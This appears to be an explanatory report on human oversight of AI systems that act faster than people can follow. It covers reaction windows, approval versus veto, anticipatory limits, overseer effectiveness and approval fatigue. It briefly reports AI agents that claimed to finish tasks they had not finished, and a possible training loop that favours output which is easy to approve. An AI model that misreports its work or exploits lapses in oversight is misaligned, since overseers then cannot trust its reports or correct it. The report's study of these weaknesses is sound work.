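# Explainability and human oversight of AI systems that act faster than people can monitor them

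## How an AI system comes to act faster than people can monitor it

Human oversight of an AI system means that people can follow what the system does and correct it. Explainability means that people can find out why the system did it. Lawmakers ask for both, and the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. But many systems now act on their own outputs faster than any person can. A car brakes before its driver has noticed the obstacle. A payment network scores a card purchase while the customer is still at the till. Groups of programs built on language models work through long tasks and exchange messages that nobody reads at the time.

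The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), a paper on what "human in the loop" means, adopts the Act's definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market or into service. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. For example, the firm that builds a credit-scoring model is a provider, and the bank that runs it on applicants is a deployer. The provider can spend months on the design before the system handles any cases, but the deployer's staff have much less time because they are on duty when something goes wrong.

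Human oversight is meant to prevent or limit harm, including the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights named in *Article 14* of the EU AI Act. It therefore requires a person who can change what happens, not just someone who is present. Explanations are meant to help that person interpret an output correctly before relying on it or overriding it. They also give people affected by a decision, such as a refused borrower, something to check and contest. An explanation may still be useful to the borrower a week later, but an intervention that comes after the harm does nothing for that case.

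### Latency and throughput

An AI system can be fast because it has low latency, meaning little time passes between an input and the system's output or action, or because it has high throughput, meaning it makes many decisions in a given time. A system that handles many cases in parallel can have very high throughput even if its latency is ordinary.

Some of the most extreme speeds come from physics. At CMS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider, protons collide 40 million times a second, too often to store all the data, so electronics called the trigger immediately discard most of it. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (Gandrakota, 2024) describes a neural network that scores every collision within the trigger's final decision step, which has 50 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to finish. A new collision arrives every 25 nanoseconds, so that step processes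 two at once. The first stage of the trigger as a whole takes 4 microseconds, so it processes 160 at once. Gandrakota's network ran on a test copy of the system. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) reports that two such networks now run in the live trigger.

Payment companies publish their own figures in marketing material. Mastercard (2024) says that its newest fraud-scoring technology runs in less than 50 milliseconds, and that its existing service handles 143 billion transactions a year, or about 4,500 a second. Visa claims to check more than 500 risk attributes of a transaction in about one millisecond, and a Visa (2024) brochure gives a rate of 65,000 transactions a second.

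People are much slower. Simple reaction time is the minimum time a person needs to respond to a stimulus, and *Diurnal Variation in Visual Simple Reaction Time between and within Genders* reports earlier results of 231 to 397 milliseconds for visual stimuli. Francis Galton measured times below 190 milliseconds in young subjects in the nineteenth century. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) attributes part of the difference to delays that modern computers add to the measurement. Even in the 231 milliseconds a person might take to press a button, with nothing to understand or decide, Visa's system would score about 15,000 transactions at its advertised rate.

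Driving is closer to real oversight. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (Markkula et al., 2016) restates the estimates of a much-cited review: 0.70 to 0.75 seconds to brake for an event the driver fully anticipates, 1.25 seconds for a common but unexpected one such as brake lights ahead, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise. Road studies in *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* found a mean brake response time of about 1.1 seconds for an unexpected object. The 1.5 seconds is best read as a round figure for a surprised driver, and times will differ in other situations.

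### Three ways to outrun a monitor

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that speed, complexity and decision volume undermine direct review, and Baum and Laux similarly cite the speed, opacity and scale of autonomous action. It helps to consider these obstacles separately because a remedy for one may not help with another. A car, a bank and a group of software agents illustrate them.

A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers 45 metres in the 1.5 seconds that a surprised driver needs to reach the brake, so automatic emergency braking acts too quickly for the driver to intervene. Baum and Laux use it as an example of something that happens too fast for real-time correction, although a person can still adjust the brake's sensitivity beforehand. US regulators have ordered the technology for all new light vehicles in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic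 Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024). *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that it is uncertain whether the rule will take effect by its September 2029 deadline, and in what form. Computer security has the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives the example of cutting off a machine that is leaking data, and predicts that a rule requiring a person to approve each such action would be for show and would not last.

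An AI system can make too many decisions for people to monitor, even if each one is easy to review. Suppose a bank's instant-credit system decides 200 applications a second, or 17.28 million a day. A trained person could read and judge any one of them. Suppose that takes three minutes. Someone who reads for eight hours a day would get through 160 applications, so the bank would need 108,000 readers to keep up. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) distinguishes continuous real-time control, as in cars and aircraft, from case-by-case decisions, as in insurance claims. The bank's system makes case-by-case decisions, and any single application could wait for a person to review it.

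The software agents leave a record that is too long and interconnected for people to follow. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines AI agents as systems that independently take actions to pursue complex goals with limited human oversight. Suppose a company uses 40 of them to run its purchasing. Some read suppliers' mail, some compare prices, some place orders and pay, and together they write 20 entries a second to a shared log. (The numbers in this example are invented.) That is a tenth of the bank's rate, but the log is harder to monitor because its entries depend on one another. The bank can divide its files among readers because each application is independent of the others. If the company divided its log among a hundred readers, one would see a price, another would see an order, and nobody would see that the order was based on a misreading of the price.

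Research on failed runs by groups of AI agents shows that the records are hard to interpret even afterwards, without time pressure. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three experts on AI agents went through failure logs to identify the agent and the step responsible. Each expert first labelled a share of the logs, then all three debated the uncertain cases, and finally each checked another's work. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software-engineering backgrounds read complete records after some practice on examples. All three picked the same failing step in 73.88% of cases, and at least two did in 95.90%. The second figure is respectable, but a company that assigns only one person to monitor its agents has no second reading to compare.

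Experience with past failures only partly prepares people to monitor a system, because rare types of failure can take many runs to appear. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types. Random samples of 50 runs contained every broad category of failure but, on average, only 80.8% of the detailed types. It took samples of 2,000 runs to reach 99.2%.

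### The reaction-window condition

Whether a person can step into a live decision depends on a comparison of two durations. One is the reaction window: the time between the first detectable sign of a fault and the harm it causes. The other is everything the person has to get done within it. Real-time intervention is possible only if

time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + time for the action to take effect < reaction window.

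The last term on the left is easy to forget. A vehicle keeps moving while braking, and a stop command has to reach every machine running the program.

Nuclear regulators have used a similar condition for years. After a fire in a power plant, operators may have to open or close valves by hand, and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) sets out how to judge whether a plant may rely on them to do so. It defines the available time as running from the cue for an action to the adverse consequences if nobody acts. The diagnosis time and implementation time must together fit within the available time and should leave some margin. Implementation time includes fetching tools, walking to the valve and checking that the action worked.

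Two details of the nuclear scheme also apply to AI. Its timeline starts at the first indication of a fire, which may have been growing unnoticed before then, so a better detector gives operators more time to respond even though the fire grows just as fast. The Commission also distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An operator who succeeds in one attempt out of three has shown that an action is feasible. To call it reliable, the plant must show that different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high success rate. The condition should therefore not use an average reaction time, because about half of all attempts may take longer.

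An overseer could respond faster by stopping the system at every slight anomaly without trying to understand it. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes control as the capacity to make informed choices within an adequate timeframe, and stopping the system this way would hardly qualify. Enough time does not guarantee success either. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists further conditions: the overseer must have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention that would address the risk must be available. How well people do when all these conditions are met is an empirical question.

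### The three cases against the clock

Suppose an obstacle appears 70 metres ahead of the car, and full braking slows the car by 8 metres per second every second (both figures are invented). At 30 metres per second, the car needs 30² / (2 × 8), or 56.25 metres, to stop, so the brakes must come on within the first 13.75 metres. That leaves 0.46 seconds to detect the obstacle, understand the situation, decide and act. A surprised driver needs 1.5 seconds, and even a driver who fully expects the event needs 0.70 seconds, so neither could stop in time.

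The driver is in an even worse position when overseeing the automatic brake. If the brake fails, the first sign may be that it has not come on by the last moment when braking would help, which leaves the driver no time to act. If it brakes when nothing is in the way, the car slows by 12 metres per second in the 1.5 seconds the driver takes to react, and the driver behind has to respond to the sudden braking.

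The bank passes the test for any single file taken on its own. Suppose a wrongly refused applicant loses a flat unless the money comes through within two days (an invented example). Reading the file takes only three minutes, but the time to detect the error also includes the wait for a reader. A bank with 100 readers gets through 16,000 files a day, less than a tenth of one percent of what comes in. If they read the files in order of arrival, a file that joins the queue at the end of the first day waits nearly three years. The bank therefore fails the test for practically all the files that nobody opens in time.

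With the purchasing agents, people can have more time to intervene than they do in driving. An agent misreads a price at 10:00, and another pays the supplier at 10:20 (these times are also invented). In those twenty minutes the log grows by 24,000 entries, which would take a person 33 hours to read at five seconds each. The mistake is in the log from the first minute, but it looks like any other price. A person could halt all 40 agents in seconds, but would first have to find the mistake among those entries to know there was a reason to.

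### Fast systems with slow harm

In an invented example, a small lender uses the bank's scoring model unchanged, but gets only 40 applications a day and posts its refusals the next morning. A clerk reads all 40 files in two hours, before any letter goes out. The model runs as fast as it did at the bank, yet the lender comfortably meets the condition. Judging whether people can intervene therefore requires knowing how soon harm follows a decision and how many cases each reader has, as well as the system's latency.

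Gardhouse and colleagues describe a real case of slow harm, in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. The business lost money over a month because Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. Claude produced each answer quickly, but the losses grew slowly enough that a weekly check of the accounts would probably have caught them.

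One system can have several reaction windows, so the window has to be worked out separately for each kind of harm. Vami points out that a collision the CMS trigger rejects is lost for good, so no person can rescue it. People have longer to catch a badly set threshold, because it does most of its damage by discarding data hour after hour, and the CMS team tracks the trigger's rates during data-taking.

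Slowing the machine down would give people more time to monitor it, but Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, objects that human interruption often defeats the purpose of using machine learning, since speed is a large part of why people use it. He is plainly right about the car, because an emergency brake can't wait for approval. The objection is weaker for credit, where most applicants could wait a day for an answer. But at 200 applications a second, a day's delay would achieve little unless the bank also hired the 108,000 readers it would need. Delaying the agents' payments by a day would help more, though the reading would still take one person 33 hours.

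## Approving, watching, reviewing and setting limits: the kinds of human oversight

A person can influence an AI system by stepping into a live decision, approving each decision before it takes effect, reviewing decisions afterwards, or setting the limits within which the system makes them. The phrase "human in the loop" often covers all of these. Baum and Laux point out that computer scientists apply it both to an annotator who labels the training examples a system is unsure of and to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose classifying people by their causal role instead, by asking what the system would do if the person did nothing.

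### Gates and switches

By Baum and Laux's definition, a person is in the loop of a decision process if and only if the process cannot effectively produce a decision without that person's contribution. Someone whose signature is required is therefore in the loop, even if they never refuse to sign. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, modify or override a decision, or change the process itself. Someone who watches and lets every decision pass is still on the loop, because they could have intervened.

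Approval and veto windows are adjacent levels, 5 and 6, on a scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human objects within a limited time. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between the two. If the manager responsible at the purchasing company went home ill, an approval rule would halt every order and leave the warehouse short of stock, while a veto window would let every decision go ahead, including mistaken payments. To tell which arrangement a firm really has, an inspector could ask what happens when nobody answers.

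The same person may have to approve one decision but only be able to override another. Baum and Laux describe an autonomous vehicle that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, but picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes. Saying that a vehicle "has a human in the loop" therefore means little unless we know which decision it refers to.

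### Before, during and after the decision

A human on the loop can act at different times. In Baum and Laux's terms, a synchronous overseer watches in real time and can intervene immediately. An asynchronous overseer reviews logs at intervals and corrects the system's future behaviour. An anticipatory overseer sets constraints before the system acts and revises them after seeing how it behaves.

Baum and Laux count oversight as real-time if the person can intervene before the output takes effect, however long that takes. The small lender from the earlier example posts its refusals the next morning, so a clerk who reads them first and can stop any of them is a real-time overseer, even though the model finished hours before. They call this "synchronous with latency". An engineer who learns within a second that a car has braked for no reason is reviewing after the fact, because the car has already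 braked.

The table applies each category to the three cases. Adjusting the brake is Baum and Laux's own example, and the other arrangements are invented.

| | Emergency brake | Instant credit | Purchasing agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval (gate) | Impossible, since the brake cannot wait | No refusal goes out until a clerk signs it | No payment above €10,000 goes out until a manager approves it |
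| Real time (switch) | Impossible, since the car has braked before the driver can react | Refusals wait overnight, and a clerk can pull any of them | Payments wait an hour, and a manager can stop any of them |
| After the fact (switch) | Engineers study records of false braking and correct the software | Staff review some refusals each week and adjust the model | An accountant checks the month's spending and changes the agents' instructions |
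| In advance (switch) | Someone sets the brake's sensitivity and trigger distance | The bank sets a loan size above which a person decides | The company sets a spending cap and a list of suppliers |

The bank and the company can fill every row, but at their volumes they could staff the first two for only a small share of decisions. The third row has a different weakness, because only real-time intervention can change a given decision. A weekly review may improve the model without helping an applicant who lost a flat earlier that week.

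### From position to oversight

A person can hold one of these positions without overseeing anything. Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system consciously and can intervene when necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks it creates. They leave open how much reduction counts as "substantial". A clerk who must click "approve" on every refusal and never reads the files is in the loop but does not meet this definition. Baum and Laux also treat an overseer as always a switch and never a gatekeeper, because a gatekeeper is part of the process. If one person has to do both jobs, they recommend adding an independent overseer at another level of the organisation, because people who run a process are badly placed to criticise it.

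*Keeping an Eye on AI*, which came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people must monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harms less likely and less severe. The definition does not require anyone to inspect every decision, but a bank that set its lending limits and never looked at the results would not meet it.

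The Dagstuhl researchers also divide oversight into at least three layers, by what the overseers are trying to correct. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on a patient. Systemic oversight deals with the system's general behaviour, as when a designer notices a model's performance drifting and retrains it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital's compliance officer orders retraining in response to patient reports. At the bank, a clerk with a queue of files might do the first job, an analyst comparing refusal rates across groups of applicants might do the second, and a lawyer who can make the bank withdraw the model might do the third.

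The layers let people oversee a system at a pace they can manage. But when the researchers tried their scheme on a hiring system, they found that dividing the work created a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. They concede that real-time oversight "may be infeasible" for systems made of many interacting agents, which might also need guardrails set before deployment.

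### Meaningful human control

Debates about autonomous weapons raised the same problem earlier. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes these weapons as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), the person who activates one may not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. According to Liu and Xu, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, and by 2014 it was central to United Nations talks.

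The phrase "meaningful human control" includes the word "meaningful" because an operator's presence alone guarantees little. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) lists the operator's difficulties: little time, limited information, and biases caused by how the machine presents that information.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently. The paper's example of failure is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It did well on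 its test photographs but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A credit model that refused people because of their postcode, when the bank cared only about whether they could repay, would fail in the same way, however good its overall results.

Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, nobody is in meaningful control of a weapon if its programmers know its limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. A bank could easily be in the same position if the provider's engineers knew the model's weaknesses and the lending manager who answered for refusals did not.

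These conditions do not mention speed, which matters in a dispute about weapons. The philosopher Peter Asaro and others hold that a human must make a "near-time decision" to launch each attack. Roorda, a writer on targeting, replies that commanders can keep control by following NATO's targeting procedures when they plan the operation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda on the general point that a controller need not be close to the outcome in space or time. But they doubt that commanders now understand autonomous weapons well enough to satisfy tracing, and they think the robots of their day could not track the laws of war on a battlefield. They also warn that control does not make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is culpable because he or she controls it.

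Governments have not settled what the term requires. Liu and Xu report that it has broad support as an ideal but no universally accepted definition. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. In November, the parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument on these weapons, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

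### The case for anticipatory oversight

To control a system from a distance, people need some way to get their reasons into it beforehand. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Approving each message would defeat the purpose of having the agent. Periodic reviews of its general behaviour may come too late, because some harms show only after they have built up. Over a week, the agent declines many meetings, each for a sensible reason, but most of the people it turns away are students, who tend to ask at short notice. The leader would object to this pattern, though she might have accepted each refusal on its own.

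The authors' answer is a "normative agenda", which the principal (the person for whom the agent acts) writes before the agent starts and keeps revising. It has four kinds of content:

- purposes, which the agent is to pursue
- authorisation boundaries, which fix what it may and may not do
- considerations, meaning the values and commitments to weigh when the rules do not settle a case
- escalation triggers, which are conditions for handing the matter back to a human.

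A hypothetical agenda for the purchasing agents might have the purpose of keeping the warehouse stocked, a boundary that allows only approved suppliers, and a consideration against depending on any one of them. A trigger could hold a payment and call a manager whenever a price differs by more than 20% from last quarter's average. If the misread price in the earlier example differed by more than that, the manager would know twenty minutes before the payment and have one entry to check instead of 24,000. A 15% error would not activate the trigger, so the payment would still go through.

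Limits set in advance can make real-time oversight possible again for the few cases they pick out. Baum and colleagues therefore present anticipatory oversight as a complement to watching and reviewing.

Nobody could write a complete agenda at the first attempt, because some interactions between considerations only show up in real cases. The research leader may let her agent turn down journalists, then find that one of them is an old collaborator. The paper describes a cycle in which the principal specifies the agenda, the agent acts, and the principal inspects what it did and revises the agenda. When the research leader sees how many students the agent turned away, she realizes that she is committed to mentoring, which she had never written down.

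This cycle requires software that can represent reasons with exceptions and apply each revision before the next inspection. The records must also be readable by the person reviewing them. A million machine-readable justifications would not meet that requirement.

### Who answers when it fails

Baum and colleagues identify four kinds of failure and say who is responsible for each. In a specification failure, the principal wrote an agenda that was incomplete or wrong for the job. In an inspection failure, nobody properly checked the agent's records against the agenda. The principal is responsible for both, unless the records were unreadable, in which case the provider is responsible. The provider is also responsible for translation failures, where the software cannot put a sound agenda into a form the agent can use, and for compliance failures, where the agent departs from the agenda while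 operating.

Sometimes harm occurs even though the agenda was reasonable and everyone did their job. Baum and colleagues hold that the principal must still give an account of what happened, which they call strict moral answerability. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people cannot be answerable for a harm they had no opportunity to respond to at the time. Baum and colleagues reply that the principal had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against harms of that type. Their reply is persuasive partly because she owes only an explanation, and may be able to show that she was not to blame. They leave open who must pay compensation.

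Their account covers a single person supervising one or more agents, and they say it would need further work for agents that negotiate jointly or for a principal that is an institution. The purchasing company is an institution, so applying the account to it is an extrapolation. They also admit that a firm could keep an agenda and a schedule of inspections for show. They would postpone using a high-risk agent that cannot meet the conditions, and they think the record of deployed agents suggests that the conditions are not yet met in any demanding sense. In one study they cite, agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished.

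### The argument that fast systems cannot be overseen

A sceptic could accept all these distinctions and still deny that setting limits is oversight. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To oversee a system, a human must have the power to change a single decision before it takes effect.
2. No human has that power over an emergency brake, an instant-credit system or a large group of software agents.
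3. Therefore nobody can oversee these systems.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The second premise is true of the brake. It is less clear for the bank, where a clerk could pull any file before the refusal went out but could not read all of them. The purchasing manager can halt all 40 agents but usually has no way to know when to. The second premise is true of the bank and the purchasing system only if "power" means the power to make an informed intervention in every case.

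One objection is that firms could slow the system down. Baum and Laux's test supports this, since an after-the-fact review becomes real-time oversight if the output is held back until someone has reviewed it. The bank would need 108,000 readers to hold back every application, but only 11 to hold back one in 10,000, which is 1,728 files a day. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends this sort of selective review, with extra authorisation and human attention for the decisions that could do the most damage. The second premise is then false for the files the bank holds back, but it still applies to the other 9,999 in every 10,000. The bank must also decide beforehand which files to hold, so it is already relying on limits set in advance.

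The first premise is the more doubtful one. For Baum and Laux, a human on the loop can change "P itself", the decision process, as well as its outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* defines oversight by whether harms become rarer and milder, and someone who corrects a brake's trigger distance may prevent more crashes than any driver could by watching it. Baum and Laux both contributed to that paper, so its agreement with them is weak corroboration. But if the point of oversight is to prevent harm, as the EU's AI Act has it, it is hard to see why only one method of preventing harm should count. The same reasoning answers a sceptic who objects that these writers defined oversight to suit themselves.

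The premise has some force where people are owed a human judgment on their own case. Asaro takes roughly this view of attacks in war, and making weapons more accurate on average would not address that objection. Anyone who takes this view of a decision should conclude that a machine ought not to make it alone, at any speed. The view is hard to defend for emergency braking, because a driver who insisted on judging each case would hit the obstacle.

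Baum and Laux distinguish anticipatory oversight from ordinary design, which also constrains what a product will do, by three features taken together: it acts on a system already in service, it concerns a particular setting in which someone uses that system, and people can revise the limits after inspecting how the system behaves. They regard the last as the most important. A manufacturer that permanently fixed a brake's sensitivity at the factory would be designing it, whereas a fleet operator that adjusted the sensitivity within a permitted range, after studying false alarms on its own routes, would be exercising anticipatory oversight.

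This answer works only for limits that someone revisits. If a bank can change a setting but never examines it, the setting protects applicants no better than a fixed one, and the bank fails Baum and Laux's own requirement that an overseer be prepared to monitor and intervene. The time between reviews also matters, because the system keeps applying the old limits until someone corrects them. At 17.28 million applications a day, a threshold that wrongly refused one applicant in a hundred would turn away about 1.2 million people in a week. If the bank checked every day and corrected the threshold at once, it would turn away about 173,000.

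## What makes oversight effective, and how well people do it

A person can be well placed to correct an AI system and still do no good there. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and ask what someone needs in order to reduce it. On their account, an overseer is effective if and only if he or she has all of the following:

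- causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects
- epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it
- self-control, the ability to decide on any available course of action and carry it out
- fitting intentions, the wish to reduce risks while giving proper weight to other interests.

A broken stop button gives its operator no causal power, and neither does a right to object if the organisation ignores objections by default. Self-control includes keeping one's attention on the task. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles where so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander. That overseer lacks self-control, even though they aren't lazy. Someone who presses a stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a factory robot injures a worker, does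 have self-control, so the definition allows very fast interventions.

Each of the four conditions can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much of each a given job requires, so a regulator who adopted their definition would have to decide that for each kind of system.

### What speed takes away first

In the car, the driver loses causal power first. Even one who knew exactly what was about to happen could not brake within the 0.46 seconds available.

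The bank's clerk keeps her causal power but loses epistemic access. She could see the mistake if she opened the right file, but she doesn't know which of the day's millions of files to open.

The manager of the purchasing agents also loses epistemic access first, and he loses more of it than the clerk does. Even if he happened to open the log at the misread price, he would have to compare it with the supplier's original message to learn that it was wrong. The clerk mostly needs help choosing files, while the manager also needs help understanding what he reads.

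Speed does less direct damage to an overseer's self-control and intentions. These weaken when the overseer has to repeat the same check thousands of times, or works for someone who judges them by the number of files they finish.

### Taking over from an automated car

Driving research has measured how quickly people can step in. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In each study, the car drove itself until an alert or a hazard prompted the driver to take over, and researchers timed how long the driver took to brake, steer or press a button. The average across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, and 2.25 seconds in urgent situations, such as those with a collision no more than eight seconds away. A car at 30 metres per second travels 67.5 metres in 2.25 seconds, so the driver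 in the earlier example would reach the brake 2.5 metres from the obstacle.

Average takeover times in single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average is a poor measure of how quickly drivers can respond, because it came from an experiment that gave them a 60-second countdown, and people tend to take longer when they have more time. Distraction matters more for safety. Drivers holding a phone or another device took 1.33 seconds longer than those who were not.

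Nearly all these studies used driving simulators, and the participants knew they were in an experiment. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, add that individual drivers can be much slower than average, and that collisions happen to these outliers. The meta-analysis also measured only time, so a driver who took the wheel within two seconds and swerved into the next lane would count as fast. The 2.25-second figure is therefore too optimistic to plan around, for the same reason that nuclear regulators want operators to succeed reliably and not just on average.

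### Watching for rare events

An overseer with hours to act may still miss the moment when action is necessary. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported experiments in which people watched a simulated radar display for brief signals. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, lists radiology and air-traffic control among the fields where it matters.

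*Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* compared the first and last parts of a visual monitoring task for 99 young adults. By the last part, participants were more reluctant to report a signal, worse at telling signals from the background, and more prone to lapses of attention. An employer could reduce the reluctance by assuring reviewers that they won't be punished for false alarms, but that would not prevent lapses of attention.

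Most of this research used simple sights and sounds. Results are less consistent when people have to judge numbers or other symbols. The purchasing agents' log consists of symbols, so its readers might lose either more or less than 10 percent of their accuracy in half an hour.

### Approving without looking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Sterz and colleagues explain that it is especially likely when a system works well, because people can then rationally turn their attention elsewhere. Suppose one in a thousand of the bank's refusals is wrong (an invented figure). A clerk who reads 160 files a day will meet an error about once every six working days, and her other checks will find nothing. If she starts skimming, probably nothing will go wrong for a while, a pattern psychologists call "learned carelessness".

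Many users of software agents are now asked to approve the agents' actions. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, by default asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these prompts and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

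On its own, a high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If 97% of the commands were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of them. Finding out what users miss requires showing them commands they should refuse.

Anthropic measured how often 1,053 paid testers refused a dangerous command. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This steep decline compares different people, because each tester saw only one such command.

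The company had an interest in the result, because it published the study to justify making an automated check the default in place of the prompts. It reported that the check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been careless because they worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, or more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them. Even if real users did three times as well, they would approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

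The same users are less compliant when Claude presents plans for approval, rejecting 39% of them. This suggests that they will push back when a question seems worth answering. But the figure doesn't measure how well people spot danger, since a user may reject a plan simply because he wants something else.

### Professionals with time to object

People can fail to correct a machine even when they are not rushed. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment with 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a loan or a job and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier played a lending game or done timed arithmetic, and participants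 earned more if the people they chose had performed well.

One group decided alone. A second group received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third received recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans, and the researchers warned this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

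Participants often went against the AI's advice, so automation bias is a poor explanation. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice. The advice still shifted enough choices to reverse the result for gender.

In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the participants had causal power, because they made the choice, and the warning gave them some knowledge of the problem. They most plausibly lacked fitting intentions. Most would have earned more by following either AI, and in later interviews participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation, so they may not have known enough either.

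The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this for people who use a system to do their own job. It is weaker evidence about the arrangement Baum and Laux recommend, in which a separate overseer's only task is to check for discrimination.

Policies tend to rely on human judgment. According to Sterz and colleagues, Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 policy documents found calls to limit fully automated decisions and an emphasis on human discretion. Green wants evidence that people can oversee a particular system before anyone requires them to. Sterz and colleagues consider the research more mixed than he does, and cite cases in which operators caught a machine's errors. Mixed results support his proposal, because if people can oversee some systems but not others, regulators can only find out whether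 people can oversee a particular system by testing it.

### Whether overseeing wears people down

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more an automated system can do, the less its operator practises the task and keeps track of the situation. But designers still count on the operator to step in when the system fails, which is when the work is hardest.

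Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and go further, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite studies in which people who rely on AI lose skills or think less critically, and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. They also cite interviews with experienced developers, who assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

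Many of these findings concern people who hand a task to an AI, so applying them to people who check an AI's work is an inference. The inference is stronger for a developer who used to write the code that an agent now writes, because approving the agent's work has replaced the practice that kept the developer skilled. It is weaker for a compliance officer who never made credit decisions and so had no such practice to lose.

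Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on human feedback. If a tired reviewer approves an agent's work quickly and the developer counts the approval as a success, training may favour whatever is easiest to approve, such as confident summaries and skimmable plans. The next reviewer would then have even less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and do not claim to have observed the whole loop.

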